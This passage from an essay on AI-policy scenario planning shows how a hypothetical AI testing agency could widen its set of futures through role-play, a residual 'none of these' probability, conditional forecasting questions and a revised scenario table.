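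Choosing the players is difficult, as the pandemic exercises showed when a respected former senator played the president. Someone who enjoys AI policy shouldn't play the finance minister. Players also need to agree on what AGI means and how much time they have, because participants' recommendations in RAND's 2024 AGI exercises varied dramatically with both, according to Sarma and colleagues.

In the agency's game, the finance ministry might delay half the hiring by a year. The defence ministry might get access to a company's internal model and refuse to share what it learned. The company's safety researchers might threaten to resign, and so get the agency a shortened test of one model. The agency would end up with too few staff and access to only some of the models that matter. No faction would have wanted this outcome, and a writer choosing between cooperation and rivalry would be unlikely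 to think of it.

Software can imitate part of this. In their shipping test, Abdelwahed and colleagues treated shipping lines, a manufacturer, its rivals, its supplier and the authorities as separate actors. But the analyst has to write down what each actor wants beforehand, whereas a human player can surprise even the organisers.

### Putting a number on "none of these"

These remedies all add futures that someone has thought of. To account for unforeseen futures, the agency can keep a residual category and state its probability. It should ask its staff how likely it is that its biggest problem by 2030 will be one that appears in none of its scenarios, and publish the answer alongside them.

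In the fault-tree experiment, people gave too little weight to a line for "all other problems", so adding one isn't enough. A track record is a better starting point for setting that weight. Together, the three AI works recognisably described four of the ten events of 2025 and 2026, so a new team with no other information might start at 60 per cent for "none of these". The agency might lower this to 30 per cent because it has searched more widely and cares only about its own problems. Both figures are rough, but giving the 30 per cent estimate is more honest than only saying in a foreword that the future is uncertain.

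The probability a team gives to "none of these" can guide how much money and staff time to leave uncommitted, but not what to spend them on. It could also become an excuse, since a team that always gave 90 per cent would never look wrong. The remedy is to compare the probabilities with what happens over many exercises. If a team gives 30 per cent in each of 20 exercises, the biggest problem should fall outside the set of scenarios in about six of them.

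### Tying the stories to questions with answers

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed linking scenarios to forecasting in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. Planners break each scenario into short-term questions with definite answers, and forecasters estimate the probability of each answer. As the answers come in, the planners learn which scenario the world is moving towards. One of the agency's questions could be whether a leading company will announce by the end of 2027 that it is keeping its strongest model for internal use.

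Sarma and colleagues also recommend combining forecasting with scenario planning and holding forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Their reasons are that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived, and that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results of the most influential forecasting models, which a few small teams built. They add that tests of AI progress soon become too easy, and that no real-time indicators would warn of a sudden acceleration.

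In the meantime, forecasts of milestones can give forecasters a track record. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81 per cent and another quarter at 30 per cent. OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems in September 2026, according to Live Science. On the squared-error score that Tetlock and colleagues used for borders and nuclear status, the first group gets (0.81 − 1)² ≈ 0.04 and the second does worse, with (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. We can't tell who forecasts better from one question, but we could begin to with fifty.

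Sarma and colleagues also want questions to be conditional. If forecasters put the chance that companies will withhold their models at 20 per cent under the present rules and 8 per cent with a law protecting trade secrets during testing, the agency can act on that forecast, but it wouldn't know what to do from the 20 per cent figure alone.

Most questions of this kind help people choose between the stories. A set also needs questions on which all its stories agree, because these can show that events are heading somewhere else entirely. Suppose all the agency's stories imply a 90 per cent chance that private companies will still train the leading models in 2028, while someone who believes none of the stories would say 50 per cent. The agency starts with 70 per cent on its stories and 30 on "none of these". If governments then take over the leading models, the probability of "none of these"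 becomes

(0.30 × 0.50) ÷ (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.15 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 68 per cent.

The agency should then write new scenarios instead of asking which existing one is behind schedule. The *AI 2027* team's method of measuring pace doesn't include a signal that new scenarios are needed.

Scoblic and Tetlock argued for the combination but did not test whether it makes scenario sets more complete. Good general forecasters may also need practice with AI. Sarma and colleagues describe an exercise from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and highly skilled generalists underestimated how quickly AI would improve on standard tests. The AI experts were better calibrated by the second year, but the generalists kept underestimating progress.

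### The agency's new set

The agency can now describe its biggest problem in 2030 in seven ways. The probabilities are invented and add up to 100 per cent.

| The agency's biggest problem in 2030 | Where it came from | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A race or a deal between governments changes its job | Original matrix | 10% |
| AI transforms laboratories but few workplaces, and politicians lose interest in testing | Combinations | 10% |
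| Companies keep their strongest models for their own use | Scenario discovery | 20% |
| More models arrive than it can test | Scenario discovery | 10% |
| One of its own tests does damage, and companies stop cooperating | Observed events | 5% |
| Ministries delay its money and divide up access to models | Role-play | 15% |
| None of these | Residual category | 30% |

The four original stories share one row because they all led to the same plan. Spending the whole budget on hiring people for twelve tests a year now looks like a poor choice. The agency would do better to negotiate access to models before companies use them internally, isolate its test computers, and leave some money unspent.

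An invented example can show how the remedies work, but not how well they would work in practice. This example was easy to improve because recent news had already exposed the agency's weak points. A team in 2021 would have had fewer incidents to start from, and might not have thought to vary whether companies release their models.

### What the remedies cost

A larger set is harder to use because a minister may remember four stories but not forty, and each story takes up workshop time. The agency can keep the long list for its analysts and show decision-makers only the stories that would change a decision. It can also merge stories that call for the same plan, as the original four did. The agency may again choose the wrong stories, but its analysts will have a written list of what they left out and can reconsider it later.

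Language models could produce hundreds of stories with little effort, but they may repeat familiar plots because they are trained on what people have already written. Suppose a model writes the usual story 90 per cent of the time and divides the rest evenly among nine other outcomes. After 100 stories, each of those nine has about a one in three chance of never having appeared, so about three will probably be missing. A simple remedy, used in Polyscene, is to forbid every outcome that has already come up. Abdelwahed and colleagues add that stories from language models read smoothly but are often inconsistent.

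Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review by Sarma and colleagues. The team checked for blind spots that the models might share and found no systematic bias. Yet the review largely assumes that AI investment and progress will continue, and it deliberately doesn't develop a scenario of long stagnation. The researchers say that people made all the substantive decisions, so this omission isn't evidence of bias in the models. But it shows how easily a careful team can leave out an uneventful future, even when writing about gaps in the field.

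A more basic objection is that good plans shouldn't need much prediction. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that help whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. They argue that better forecasting would still show decision-makers what to watch and when to change plans that depend on timing. They suggest setting explicit triggers for a rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects unaided. But they warn that policy has changed little even though AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable.

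The objection is right about dates, since an agency with good testers and flexible contracts doesn't need to know whether a breakthrough will come in 2028 or 2031. But planners can only call a plan robust after checking it against some set of futures. The agency's hiring plan worked in all four original stories but failed in a future nobody had included, where companies kept their strongest models to themselves. The value of uncommitted money and staff who can switch tasks quickly depends less on which futures planners list, though even these are of little use if the agency can't access the models.
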